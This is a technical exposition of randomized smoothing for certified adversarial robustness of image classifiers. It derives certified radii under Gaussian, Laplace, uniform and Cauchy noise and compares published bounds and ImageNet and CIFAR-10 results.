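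The formula does not contain the number of coordinates d, but larger images can tolerate more noise and so can have larger certified radii. Cohen and colleagues show this with a construction that turns any smoothed classifier for small images into one for images of twice the width and height. The new base classifier averages each block of four pixels and passes the result to the old one. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new smoothed classifier can use noise with standard deviation 2σ and make the same predictions, which doubles the certified radius. A shift that changes every pixel by a fixed amount also has twice the ℓ2 norm in the larger image, so the guarantee against such shifts stays the same.

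### An exact case and an extreme one

A two-class linear classifier divides the input space along a plane, and the shortest shift that changes its prediction has length D, the distance from the input to the plane. Smoothing does not change the classifier's predictions, because Gaussian noise centred at an input puts more than half its probability on that input's side of the plane. The top-class probability is Φ(D/σ), so the formula gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D. The certified radius equals the true distance for every σ, and some shift just beyond it changes the prediction.

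For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input coordinate, here with σ = 1. The base classifier returns class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. At x = 0, class A has a probability of about 0.54, so the certified radius is about 0.1. But class B is most likely when the input is at the centre of its interval, so moving the input in either direction makes class A more likely, and no shift can change the smoothed prediction. A slightly wider interval can bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero while the true radius remains infinite.

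### Two earlier radii

The first proof that smoothing gives a guaranteed radius came from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one record in a database can affect the output of a randomized computation. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. In this setting, privacy with parameters β and γ means that the probability of any region at one input is at most e^β times its probability at the other, plus γ. After the shift, the top class therefore keeps at least e^(−β)(p_A − γ), and a rival has at most e^β p_B + γ. The prediction is stable if

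p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β) γ.

By a standard result in differential privacy, Gaussian noise meets the privacy condition when σ = (‖δ‖₂/β) √(2 ln(1.25/γ)) and β ≤ 1. The radius is the length of the longest shift δ that satisfies both conditions, maximized over β.

This radius is small partly because the argument replaces the curved growth function with a straight line above it, which overestimates how much a rival class's probability can grow. The limit on β also caps the radius at about 0.57σ, even if p_A is 1.

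The method nevertheless produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues added noise inside a small denoising network placed in front of an existing image classifier. They certified 60% accuracy against ℓ2 shifts of up to 0.1, while ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius from the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, with one measure for each order a > 1. Between Gaussian noise around x and around x + δ, the divergence of order a is a‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). Running the base classifier on the noisy copies cannot increase it, so the distributions of labels at the two inputs are at least as close as the noise distributions. Li and colleagues then calculated how large the divergence must be before the most probable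 label can change. When p_B = 1 − p_A, their radius is the largest value over all orders a > 1 of

σ √( −(2/a) log(2M) ), with M = ( (p_A^(1−a) + p_B^(1−a))/2 )^(1/(1−a)).

This radius has no fixed ceiling, but it still falls short of the true worst case because one divergence cannot capture the whole likelihood ratio. Cohen and colleagues closed the gap in 2019 with the Neyman–Pearson argument. The three formulas give these radii for σ = 1 and p_B = 1 − p_A:

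| p_A | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |

All three columns describe the same smoothed classifier, with the same network and noise. At p_A = 0.9, the better proof more than triples the guaranteed radius.

### A second proof of the tight radius

A few months later, Salman, Yang and colleagues derived the same radius in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) by bounding how fast the smoothed probability can change. Let h be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over the noise ε. They proved that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean distance.

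The proof bounds how fast Φ⁻¹(ĥ) can rise in a unit direction u at a point x where ĥ(x) = p. The rate at which ĥ rises is the average of h(x + ε)(ε·u), divided by σ². Among all functions h with average p, this rate is largest for the one that equals 1 on the noise values with the largest component along u and 0 elsewhere. Those noise values again form a half-space, and the resulting rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule Φ⁻¹(ĥ) rises at a rate of at most 1/σ.

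The result implies that a shift δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) for the top class by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, which is the bound from the half-space calculation. The shift also raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) for a rival class by at most the same amount. Combining the two bounds gives the two-class radius.

The transformation Φ⁻¹ matters because a probability near 1 falls slowly at first and faster as it approaches 1/2. Salman and colleagues also prove that ĥ itself changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance. This simpler bound doesn't account for the slow initial fall, so it gives a radius of only 0.50σ at p_A = 0.9 and never more than 0.63σ.

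Since h can take any value between 0 and 1, the result also covers averaged scores as well as votes. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, used a result of this kind for saliency maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. Suppose two pixels have average scores s and t. The first pixel's score stays at least as high as the second's under every shift of length up to ρ if

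Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ t.

This is the same as the two-class condition, except that the scores need not be probabilities of competing classes. Estimating the scores is harder than counting votes, because an ImageNet picture has 150,528 of them and the error bounds must hold for all of them at once. Levine and colleagues found that with the 50 noisy copies usually used for these maps, two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, for any certificate to be possible, so they used 8,192 copies.

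### Certified accuracy since 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, whose accuracies on unaltered images were 67%, 57% and 44%. The first had the best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (49%), the second at 1.0 (37%) and the third at 3.0 (12%). A user has to choose σ in advance, and a larger σ gives more protection at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The base classifier performed best when the noise in training matched the noise at prediction. Training with too little noise appeared to do more harm than training with too much.

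Later improvements came mostly from better base classifiers, because the formula for the radius was already tight. Salman and colleagues trained on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier. At each training step they averaged the network's class probabilities over one to eight noisy copies of an image, changed the image to lower the average for the correct class, and trained on noisy copies of the result. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier directly, gave noticeably weaker certificates.

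A more recent approach places a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier and uses the two together as the base classifier. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested this combination with 10,000 samples per image, a tenth of the number Cohen and colleagues used. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

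| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Diffusion model, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion model, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At σ = 0.5, the diffusion model adds 18 percentage points at radius 0.5 but only about 6 at radius 1.5. At radius 2.0, none of the classifiers in the table reaches the 28% that Salman and colleagues reported in 2019. The pattern on CIFAR-10 is similar. At radius 0.5, the diffusion model without further training reached 57%, compared with 43% for Cohen and colleagues and 58% for Salman and colleagues. At radius 1.0, the figures were 29%, 22% and 38% respectively. In 2026 experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues,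 ordinary smoothing certified 54.7% of ImageNet inputs at radius 0.5, which doesn't suggest a large improvement over the earlier results.

The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly, so the classifier receives images unlike its training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this problem by training the classifier on the most damaging of these errors. On handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

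The last row of the table comes from Sun and colleagues, who use one smoothed classifier to select σ for each image and another to label the image with noise of that size. The first has a certified radius within which its choice of σ cannot change. Inside that radius, the second behaves like an ordinary smoothed classifier with fixed noise, so the usual formula applies. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add up.

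This gives one classifier with 74.0% ordinary accuracy and 17.0% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, where fixed noise of 0.5 gives zero certified accuracy. At radius 1.0 its certified accuracy is 48.0%, compared with 41.0% for an earlier method that also varies the noise. But fixed noise of 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy than either method at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Certification takes about 23 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.

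## Laplace noise and the ℓ1 radius

Laplace noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate of the input, with density exp(−|z|/λ)/(2λ) and variance σ² = 2λ². The density peaks sharply at zero and falls by a factor of e for every distance λ from zero. The density of the whole noise vector is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), so it depends only on the noise's ℓ1 norm. The certified radius has a simple formula when shifts are also measured in the ℓ1 norm.

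### One coordinate

Take an input with a single coordinate and a shift δ > 0. The likelihood ratio is

q(z − δ)/q(z) = exp( (|z| − |z − δ|)/λ ).

The exponent depends on the difference between z's distance to 0 and its distance to δ. Every z below 0 is closer to 0 by exactly δ, and every z above δ is closer to δ by the same amount. The ratio is therefore constant in each of these regions and rises only between them.

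| Noise value z | below 0 | between 0 and δ | above δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | e^(−δ/λ) | e^((2z−δ)/λ) | e^(δ/λ) |
| Probability at x | 1/2 | (1 − e^(−δ/λ))/2 | e^(−δ/λ)/2 |
| Probability at x + δ | e^(−δ/λ)/2 | (1 − e^(−δ/λ))/2 | 1/2 |

The worst-case classifier assigns noise values to the top class from left to right. With p_A above 1/2, the top class receives the whole zone below 0 and then moves into the middle zone. If the shift is short, it fills the middle zone too and takes part of the zone above δ. The other classes, with total probability 1 − p_A, then lie entirely where the ratio is e^(δ/λ), so the shift multiplies their probability by that factor. The top class keeps

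L(p_A, δ) = 1 − e^(δ/λ) (1 − p_A).

This is above 1/2 exactly when δ is shorter than

R = −λ log(2(1 − p_A)),

where log is the natural logarithm. For shifts longer than R, the filling stops inside the middle zone and the top class keeps e^(−δ/λ)/(4(1 − p_A)), which is below 1/2. So R is the certified radius.

For p_A = 0.9 and λ = 1, the radius is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Under a shift of δ = 1, the worst-case region for the top class includes the whole zone below 0, whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.184, and the whole middle zone, whose probability stays at 0.316. The remaining 0.084 comes from the zone above δ, where the shift multiplies probability by 2.72, so it becomes 0.228. The top class keeps a total probability of 0.73. A shift of 2, which is outside the radius, could reduce it to 0.34.

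Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, obtained both formulas for L without the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They start from a bound that holds for every number κ ≥ 0:

L(p_A, δ) ≥ κ p_A − ∫ max(0, κ q(z) − q(z − δ)) dz.

The best choice of κ makes this an equality. For Laplace noise and a short shift, the best κ is e^(δ/λ), the largest value of the ratio. With this κ, the difference inside the integral is never negative, so the integral equals κ − 1 and the bound becomes 1 − e^(δ/λ)(1 − p_A).

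The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, and each halving of 1 − p_A adds 0.69λ. With α = 0.001, the sampling ceiling on p_A limits the radius to 4.29λ for 1,000 samples, 6.58λ for 10,000 and 8.89λ for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in samples raises this limit by about 2.30λ.

### A ratio with atoms

The likelihood ratio at a random noise sample z is a random variable. Its distribution is continuous for Gaussian noise but mixed for Laplace noise, with a continuous part and two atoms (single values that have positive probability). When δ = λ, the atoms are 0.37, with probability 0.5, and 2.72, with probability 0.184. The remaining probability of 0.316 is spread continuously between them.

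Teng, Lee and Yuan (2019) used this mixed variable in *ℓ1 Adversarial Robustness Certificates*, which both Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues credit with the Laplace radius. The ratio is a single number, so applying the Neyman–Pearson lemma requires only the probability of each of its values, even though the noise may have thousands of coordinates and the region where the ratio lies below a threshold can have a complicated shape.

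For a shift of several coordinates, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of independent terms:

log( q(z − δ)/q(z) ) = Σ ( |zᵢ| − |zᵢ − δᵢ| )/λ.

Each nonzero entry δᵢ contributes a term with atoms at −|δᵢ|/λ and |δᵢ|/λ. The sum reaches its maximum, ‖δ‖₁/λ, only when every term does. If the shift changes k coordinates, the noise values with the maximum ratio have probability 2^(−k) after the shift. That is one half for a shift along one axis, but less than 0.1% for a shift that changes ten coordinates. The other classes gain most from noise values with high ratios, so an adversary who spreads a shift of fixed ℓ1 length over many coordinates has less to gain. (For ℓ∞ shifts the worst case does change every coordinate, and the sum then has no simple distribution.)

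Suppose the input has two coordinates, with λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9 again. A shift of ℓ1 length 1.61 along one axis lowers the top class's probability to 0.5 in the worst case. If the adversary splits the same length equally between the two coordinates, the probability stays at or above 0.58, and we can certify equal shifts up to an ℓ1 length of 1.96. The set of certifiable shifts therefore extends beyond the flat sides of the ℓ1 ball of radius 1.61, and the two boundaries meet only at the ball's corners, which lie on the axes. Unlike the set for Gaussian noise, this set is not a ball.

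Zhang and colleagues prove that an axis shift is always the worst in the ℓ1 ball. If a shift changes two coordinates by different amounts, moving some of the smaller change to the larger one keeps the ℓ1 length the same and never raises L. Repeating this eventually puts the whole shift in one coordinate. The same proof covers densities proportional to ‖z‖₁^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), which put more of the noise near zero. There is no formula for L with these densities, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it by sampling along the axis.

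### Bounding the speed instead of the distance

Yang and colleagues derive the radius for the whole ball with a different method, the differential method, which also works for many other noises. It generalizes the proof that Salman and colleagues gave for Gaussian noise. The method bounds how fast the probability of the other classes can grow as the input moves. It then uses that bound, rather than the effect of a complete shift, to calculate how far the input must move before that probability reaches 1/2.

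Let p be the total probability of all classes other than the top one. It starts at 1 − p_A. Let the input move in a straight line in direction u, where u has length 1 in the chosen norm, and let t be the distance travelled. Write the noise density as q(z) proportional to exp(−ψ(z)). The base classifier can jump from one class to another, so we cannot differentiate it, but we can differentiate the density. If U is the set of noise values that currently lead to a class other than the top one, then

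dp/dt = ∫ (u·∇ψ(z)) q(z) dz, with the integral taken over U.

The gain of a noise value z is u·∇ψ(z), the rate at which the log-likelihood ratio at z begins to grow as the input moves in direction u. The formula requires a density without jumps. Laplace noise meets this requirement because its density has only kinks, and these occur at noise values whose total probability is zero.

We know only that U has probability p. The integral is largest if U consists of the noise values with the highest gain, added in decreasing order of gain until their total probability reaches p. This is the filling argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with gains in place of likelihood ratios.

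The direction u is also unknown. For any fixed U, the integral is linear in u, and a linear function on a ball reaches its maximum at a vertex. The ℓ1 ball has only 2d vertices, the directions that raise or lower a single coordinate. Laplace noise is symmetric across them, so it is enough to examine one. (For the ℓ2 ball, every point on the surface is a vertex, and for the ℓ∞ ball the vertices are its 2^d corners.) Let Φ(p) be the highest rate over all vertices and all regions of probability p, not the normal distribution function of the Gaussian formulas.

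At every point of the path, p rises by at most Φ(p) per unit of distance. Raising it by a small amount dp therefore takes a distance of at least dp/Φ(p). Adding up these distances from 1 − p_A to 1/2 gives

R = ∫ dp/Φ(p), from p = 1 − p_A to p = 1/2.

No shift shorter than R can bring the other classes to 1/2, because the speed limit holds at every input and in every direction.

For Laplace noise, ψ(z) = ‖z‖₁/λ. If the input moves along the first coordinate, the gain is 1/λ when the noise in that coordinate is positive and −1/λ when it is negative. Each case has probability 1/2. A region with probability p of at most 1/2 fits entirely into the positive half, so

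Φ(p) = p/λ.

The integral of λ/p from 1 − p_A to 1/2 is λ log( (1/2)/(1 − p_A) ), which is again −λ log(2(1 − p_A)).

Because the maximum rate is proportional to p, the other classes' total probability can grow at most exponentially with distance. With λ = 1, it can at most double over every 0.69 of distance. Starting from 0.1, it could reach 0.2 at a distance of 0.69, 0.4 at 1.39 and 0.5 at 1.61.

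The rates also explain why equal shifts of two coordinates do less damage than a shift of one coordinate with the same ℓ1 norm. For equal shifts, u has two entries of 1/2, so the gain is 1/λ if the noise is positive in both coordinates, −1/λ if it is negative in both, and zero otherwise. Only a quarter of the noise has the highest gain. The total probability of the other classes can therefore grow as fast as along an axis until it reaches 1/4, but between 1/4 and 1/2 it grows at a rate of at most 1/(4λ).

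Yang and colleagues apply the same steps to noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), which depends only on the largest absolute entry of the noise. When the input moves along the first coordinate, the gain is zero unless the first entry of the noise has the largest absolute value. That entry is both the largest in absolute value and positive with probability 1/(2d). The rate is therefore at most 1/(2dλ) for every p, and the method certifies an ℓ1 radius of 2dλ(p_A − 1/2). This calculation avoids the full likelihood ratio, which would require comparing the largest absolute entries of z and z − δ.

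### When the differential radius is exact

Φ(p) is the exact worst case for an infinitely small shift. Over a longer distance, the integral uses the highest possible growth rate for the other classes' probability at every point along the path. But the region those classes occupy is fixed, and a region whose probability grows fastest at the start may gain probability more slowly later. The method is tight if a single region's probability grows at the highest rate along the entire path. Otherwise, it gives only a lower bound on the radius, though still a sound one.

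For Laplace noise, the other classes can occupy such a region, namely all points whose first coordinate is more than R above that of the original input. While the input moves towards this region, the region stays on its positive side, so the probability p that the noisy input lands there grows at the rate p/λ. This probability reaches 1/2 when the input arrives at the boundary. Yang and colleagues prove that the method is also tight for ℓ1 shifts whenever the noise coordinates are independent and have the same symmetric, log-concave density.

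The bound can fall short of the exact limit when two coordinates shift by equal amounts. With λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the bound has the region's probability grow from 0.1 to 1/4 over a distance of log 2.5 = 0.92, then from 1/4 to 1/2 at a rate of 1/4, over a distance of 1. The method certifies a length of 1.92 in this direction, whereas the exact limit is 1.96. To grow at the full rate until its probability reaches 1/4, the region must by then be the quadrant where both noise coordinates are positive. As the input moves further, the quadrant also includes noise values that are negative in both coordinates, and these slow its growth. The shortfall doesn't affect the certified radius, because axis shifts already limit the radius to 1.61.

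Yang and colleagues compared the differential radius with the exact radius for ℓ2 shifts and noise with density proportional to exp(−√d ‖z‖₂), a case where the exact radius can be computed numerically. The differential radius was very slightly too small in 2 and 4 dimensions. In 32 and 1,024 dimensions they could not distinguish the two, so with this noise the loss is negligible for images.

Even a tight radius can be improved if we know more about the adversary. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, note that valid images have pixel values between 0 and 1 and that a system can easily detect inputs outside this range. They use this to derive new certificates that significantly improve ℓ1 robustness.

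In the Laplace example, such an improvement can come from the limit on pixel values. With λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the shift that limits the radius changes one pixel by 1.61. A pixel in a valid image can change by at most 1, so the adversary must change at least two pixels. By the result of Zhang and colleagues, the worst remaining shift changes one pixel by 1 and puts the rest into another. The top class then keeps its majority up to an ℓ1 length of 1.96, so the radius for valid images is 22% larger.

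### The differential-privacy guarantee

Laplace noise is standard in differential privacy, and the defence of Lecuyer and colleagues can use it in place of Gaussian noise. By the triangle inequality, |zᵢ| − |zᵢ − δᵢ| lies between −|δᵢ| and |δᵢ|, so the likelihood ratio lies between e^(−β) and e^β, where β = ‖δ‖₁/λ. A shift by δ can therefore multiply or divide the probability of any region by at most e^β. This guarantee is pure differential privacy, the case γ = 0. It uses the two extreme values of the likelihood ratio but not how much probability lies at each.

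With γ = 0, the condition of Lecuyer and colleagues becomes p_A > e^(2β) p_B. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives the radius

(λ/2) log( p_A/(1 − p_A) ).

This is smaller than the tight radius, as the following values for λ = 1 show.

| p_A | Privacy condition | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 3.91 |

The loss comes from using the privacy guarantee twice. The condition assumes that the other classes grow by the factor e^β and that the top class shrinks by the same factor. The other classes can grow that much, because for any shift within the radius they fit into the region where the ratio is e^β. But the region where the ratio is e^(−β) contains only half of the noise probability, even for an axis shift, so a top class with more than half the probability cannot shrink by the full factor.

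When p_B = 1 − p_A, applying the privacy guarantee once is enough, because the other classes' total probability only has to stay below 1/2. The guarantee bounds this total by e^β(1 − p_A), where β = ‖δ‖₁/λ, and the bound is below 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖₁ < −λ log(2(1 − p_A)). This gives the tight radius for every shift in the ℓ1 ball, and the proof is much shorter than the one using the differential method. The argument does not work for Gaussian noise, because its likelihood ratio is unbounded.

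Privacy researchers call L the trade-off function when it is written as a function of the false-alarm rate 1 − p_A. According to *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), this function completely characterizes how hard two distributions are to tell apart. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) plots the exact function for Laplace noise together with the bound from pure differential privacy.

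For β = 1, the exact function and the bound agree when p_A is below 0.5 or above 0.816. Between these values the bound is too low. At p_A = 0.75, it is 0.32 and the exact value is 0.37. Both are below 1/2 throughout this range, so the difference never affects a certificate that uses p_A alone.

It can matter if we also bound the runner-up. An axis shift is the worst case for both classes, and comparing their exact probabilities after the shift gives, for p_A of at least 1/2,

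R = −(λ/2) log( 4(1 − p_A) p_B ).

With p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.05 and λ = 1, this radius is 1.61. The privacy condition gives 1.39, and the formula that uses only p_A gives 0.92.

If p_A is at most 1/2, the top class fits into the region where the likelihood ratio is e^(−β). A shift along one axis can then reduce the top class's probability and increase the runner-up's, each by the full factor e^β, so the privacy condition is exact and the tight radius is (λ/2) log(p_A/p_B). When the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the radius is 0.75λ.

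## Uniform and Cauchy noise: when a quantile gives the radius

Uniform noise adds an independent uniform draw from [−λ, λ] to each coordinate, so the noise vector is uniform on the cube [−λ, λ]^d and has variance σ² = λ²/3 per coordinate. The certified ℓ1 radius is a quantile of the noise in one coordinate, the value that this noise stays below with a given probability. One theorem establishes this for uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. It does not extend to heavy-tailed noise such as Cauchy noise, for which the quantile overstates the radius.

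### The overlap of two cubes

As with the rectangle in the earlier example, the top class loses at most the probability of the part of the original cube that the shifted cube does not cover, so computing L requires only the volume of the overlap.

Along coordinate i, the two cubes share a fraction 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ) of their width, provided |δᵢ| is below 2λ. The overlap's share of the volume is the product of these fractions, so the top class keeps

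L(p_A, δ) = p_A − 1 + ∏ (1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ)),

or zero if this expression is negative. We can therefore certify a shift exactly when

∏ (1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ)) > 3/2 − p_A.

To obtain a radius in a given norm, we look for the shift of each length that leaves the smallest overlap. In the ℓ1 norm this is a shift along one axis. For two coordinates with a = |δ₁|/(2λ) and b = |δ₂|/(2λ), the overlap is (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b) + ab, which is smallest for a fixed sum a + b when a or b is zero. The same argument works for any number of coordinates. An axis shift of length r leaves an overlap of 1 − r/(2λ), so the ℓ1 radius is

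R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

In the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary can change every coordinate by r at once. The overlap is then (1 − r/(2λ))^d, and the radius is

R = 2λ( 1 − (3/2 − p_A)^(1/d) ).

With λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the ℓ1 radius is 0.8. A shift of 0.8 along one axis leaves 60% of the cube in the overlap, so the top class's probability can fall by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5. The ℓ∞ radius is also 0.8 for an input with a single coordinate, but it falls to 0.45 for two coordinates and to about 0.00033 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, which is less than a tenth of one brightness step. For ℓ2 shifts, an equal change to all coordinates is again the worst case, so the ℓ2 radius is √d times the ℓ∞ radius, or about 0.018 for the same image.

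The ℓ1 radius never exceeds λ, even if p_A = 1, because a shift of λ along one axis moves half the cube outside its original position, where the base classifier may return any class. Lee and colleagues, who first derived both radii, used uniform noise only as a warm-up example and considered its ℓ1 certificate inadequate because of this limit. Yang and colleagues nevertheless obtained their best ℓ1 results with uniform noise.

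One advantage of the limit is that extra samples add little to the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, the radius is already 0.986λ, and 100,000 unanimous copies raise it only to 0.9999λ. A larger radius requires a larger λ, which makes the base classifier's task harder. Yang and colleagues tried σ up to 3.5, where λ is about 6, six times the full range of pixel values.

The base classifier needs training on such noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing of a network trained only on clean images had a certified accuracy of 10.2% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, about the same as random guessing among the ten classes. When the network was trained on noisy images, the certified accuracy was 69.8%.

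### The quantile theorem

Suppose the noise coordinates are independent and share one density q₁ that is symmetric about zero and log-concave. Let F(t) be the probability that the noise in one coordinate is at most t. Yang and colleagues prove that the tight ℓ1 radius is

R = F⁻¹(p_A).

| Noise | F(t) for t ≥ 0 | ℓ1 radius F⁻¹(p_A) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Φ(t/σ) | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) |
| Laplace | 1 − e^(−t/λ)/2 | −λ log(2(1 − p_A)) |
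| Uniform | 1/2 + t/(2λ), up to t = λ | 2λ(p_A − 1/2) |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−t/λ)) | λ log(p_A/(1 − p_A)) |

The first three rows reproduce the radii already derived. For Gaussian noise, the theorem is weaker than the earlier result, which guarantees the same radius in the ℓ2 norm and so covers many more shifts. The radius for a new noise follows from F without further calculation. The last row gives the example of logistic noise, which has a bell-shaped density with tails like those of Laplace noise.

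The family of densities proportional to exp(−|t/λ|^k) includes Laplace noise (k = 1) and Gaussian noise (k = 2), and approaches uniform noise as k grows. Every member with k ≥ 1 is log-concave, so the theorem applies to all of them.

To see why log-concavity matters, take a shift of length δ along the first axis. The densities of the other coordinates cancel in the likelihood ratio, so only the first noise coordinate t counts. Write q₁(t) as proportional to exp(−ψ(t)), where ψ is convex because q₁ is log-concave. The logarithm of the ratio is

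ψ(t) − ψ(t − δ),

which is the rise of ψ over a window of length δ ending at t. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so neither does this rise as the window moves to the right. The likelihood ratio therefore never decreases with t.

Filling the noise values in order of their ratio then amounts to filling them from left to right. The top class receives the half-line below a boundary s, and since this half-line must have probability p_A, the boundary is s = F⁻¹(p_A). After the shift, the noise is centred at δ and the top class keeps

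L(p_A, δ) = F( F⁻¹(p_A) − δ ).

Symmetric noise is equally likely to fall on either side of its centre, so the top class keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, at δ = F⁻¹(p_A). For Laplace and uniform noise, the likelihood ratio is constant over ranges of t, so other regions can be as bad as the half-line, but none is worse.

An ℓ1 ball also contains shifts that change many coordinates. For these, Yang and colleagues use the differential method, which bounds how fast the other classes' probability can grow. The gain of a noise value z along the first axis is ψ′(z₁), which never decreases with z₁, so the region that grows fastest is a tail, z₁ > c. Its probability grows at the rate q₁(c), the density at its edge, so moving the input a small distance towards the tail has the same effect as moving the tail's edge the same distance towards the input. The edge starts at c =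 F⁻¹(p_A), and the tail has probability 1/2 when c = 0. Reaching probability 1/2 takes a distance of at least F⁻¹(p_A) in any direction, because the axis directions are the vertices of the ℓ1 ball.

The formula for the gain requires a density without jumps, which excludes uniform noise. Yang and colleagues extend the method by adding the probability that enters through a jump. For the cube, all the gain comes through the front face as the cube moves, at a rate of 1/(2λ), which gives the same radius.

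### The two-class radius

The bound on the growth rate holds for any class, whatever its probability. Expressed through F, it states that F⁻¹(p), where p is a class's smoothed probability, changes by at most 1 per unit of ℓ1 distance. After a shift of ℓ1 length r, the transformed probability of the top class is at least F⁻¹(p_A) − r, and that of any rival is at most F⁻¹(p_B) + r. The top class stays ahead for all shifts shorter than

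R = ( F⁻¹(p_A) − F⁻¹(p_B) )/2.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) derives the Gaussian two-class radius in the same way, with distances measured in the ℓ2 norm.

Because the noise is symmetric, F⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −F⁻¹(p_A), so setting p_B = 1 − p_A recovers the one-class radius. For uniform noise, the two-class radius is λ(p_A − p_B). If the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, this is 0.35λ. For Laplace noise, F has a different expression on each side of zero, so the formula reproduces both earlier two-class results, one for p_A above 1/2 and one for p_A below it.

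### Cauchy noise

A Cauchy random number of scale 1 has density

q₁(t) = 1/(π(1 + t²)).

The standard Cauchy distribution looks roughly like a Gaussian near zero, but its tails fall so slowly that it has no finite variance. One draw in ten exceeds 3.08, and one in a hundred exceeds 31.8. The distribution function is F(t) = 1/2 + arctan(t)/π, so its quantile is F⁻¹(p_A) = tan(π(p_A − 1/2)). For an input with one coordinate and p_A = 0.9, the quantile formula would give a radius of 3.08, but the correct radius is 2.11.

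The formula fails because the likelihood ratio rises and then falls again. For a shift δ it is

q₁(t − δ)/q₁(t) = (1 + t²)/(1 + (t − δ)²).

With δ = 2, the ratio rises from a minimum of 0.17 at t = −0.41 to a maximum of 5.83 at t = 2.41, then falls to 1.55 at t = 10 and 1.04 at t = 100. Very large noise values are almost equally likely before and after the shift, so assigning them to a rival class adds little to that class's probability when the shift is applied. The increase is largest when the class is assigned an interval around the maximum.

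To find the exact radius, we ask when such an interval reaches probability 1/2 after the shift. The noise values with a ratio above 1 are those closer to δ than to 0, and they have more than half the shifted probability. A region with exactly half must therefore have a threshold above 1, which makes it a bounded interval. We write its endpoints as δ + u and δ + v, where u and v are their positions relative to the shifted input.

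The shifted interval must have probability 1/2, which means that arctan v − arctan u = π/2. This holds exactly when u is negative and uv = −1. The ratio must also be the same at both endpoints:

(1 + (δ + u)²)/(1 + u²) = (1 + (δ + v)²)/(1 + v²).

Substituting v = −1/u reduces this equation to u + v = 4/δ. Since uv = −1, the interval has length v − u = (2/δ)√(δ² + 4), and the product of its original endpoints is (δ + u)(δ + v) = δ² + 3.

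Before the shift, the interval must have probability 1 − p_A, so arctan(δ + v) − arctan(δ + u) = π(1 − p_A). Taking the tangent of both sides gives

tan(π(1 − p_A)) = (v − u)/(1 + (δ + u)(δ + v)) = 2/( δ√(δ² + 4) ).

Since 1/sin² = 1 + 1/tan² for any angle, this becomes

1/sin(π(1 − p_A)) = 1 + δ²/2,

and solving for δ gives the radius

R = √( 2( 1/sin(π(1 − p_A)) − 1 ) ).

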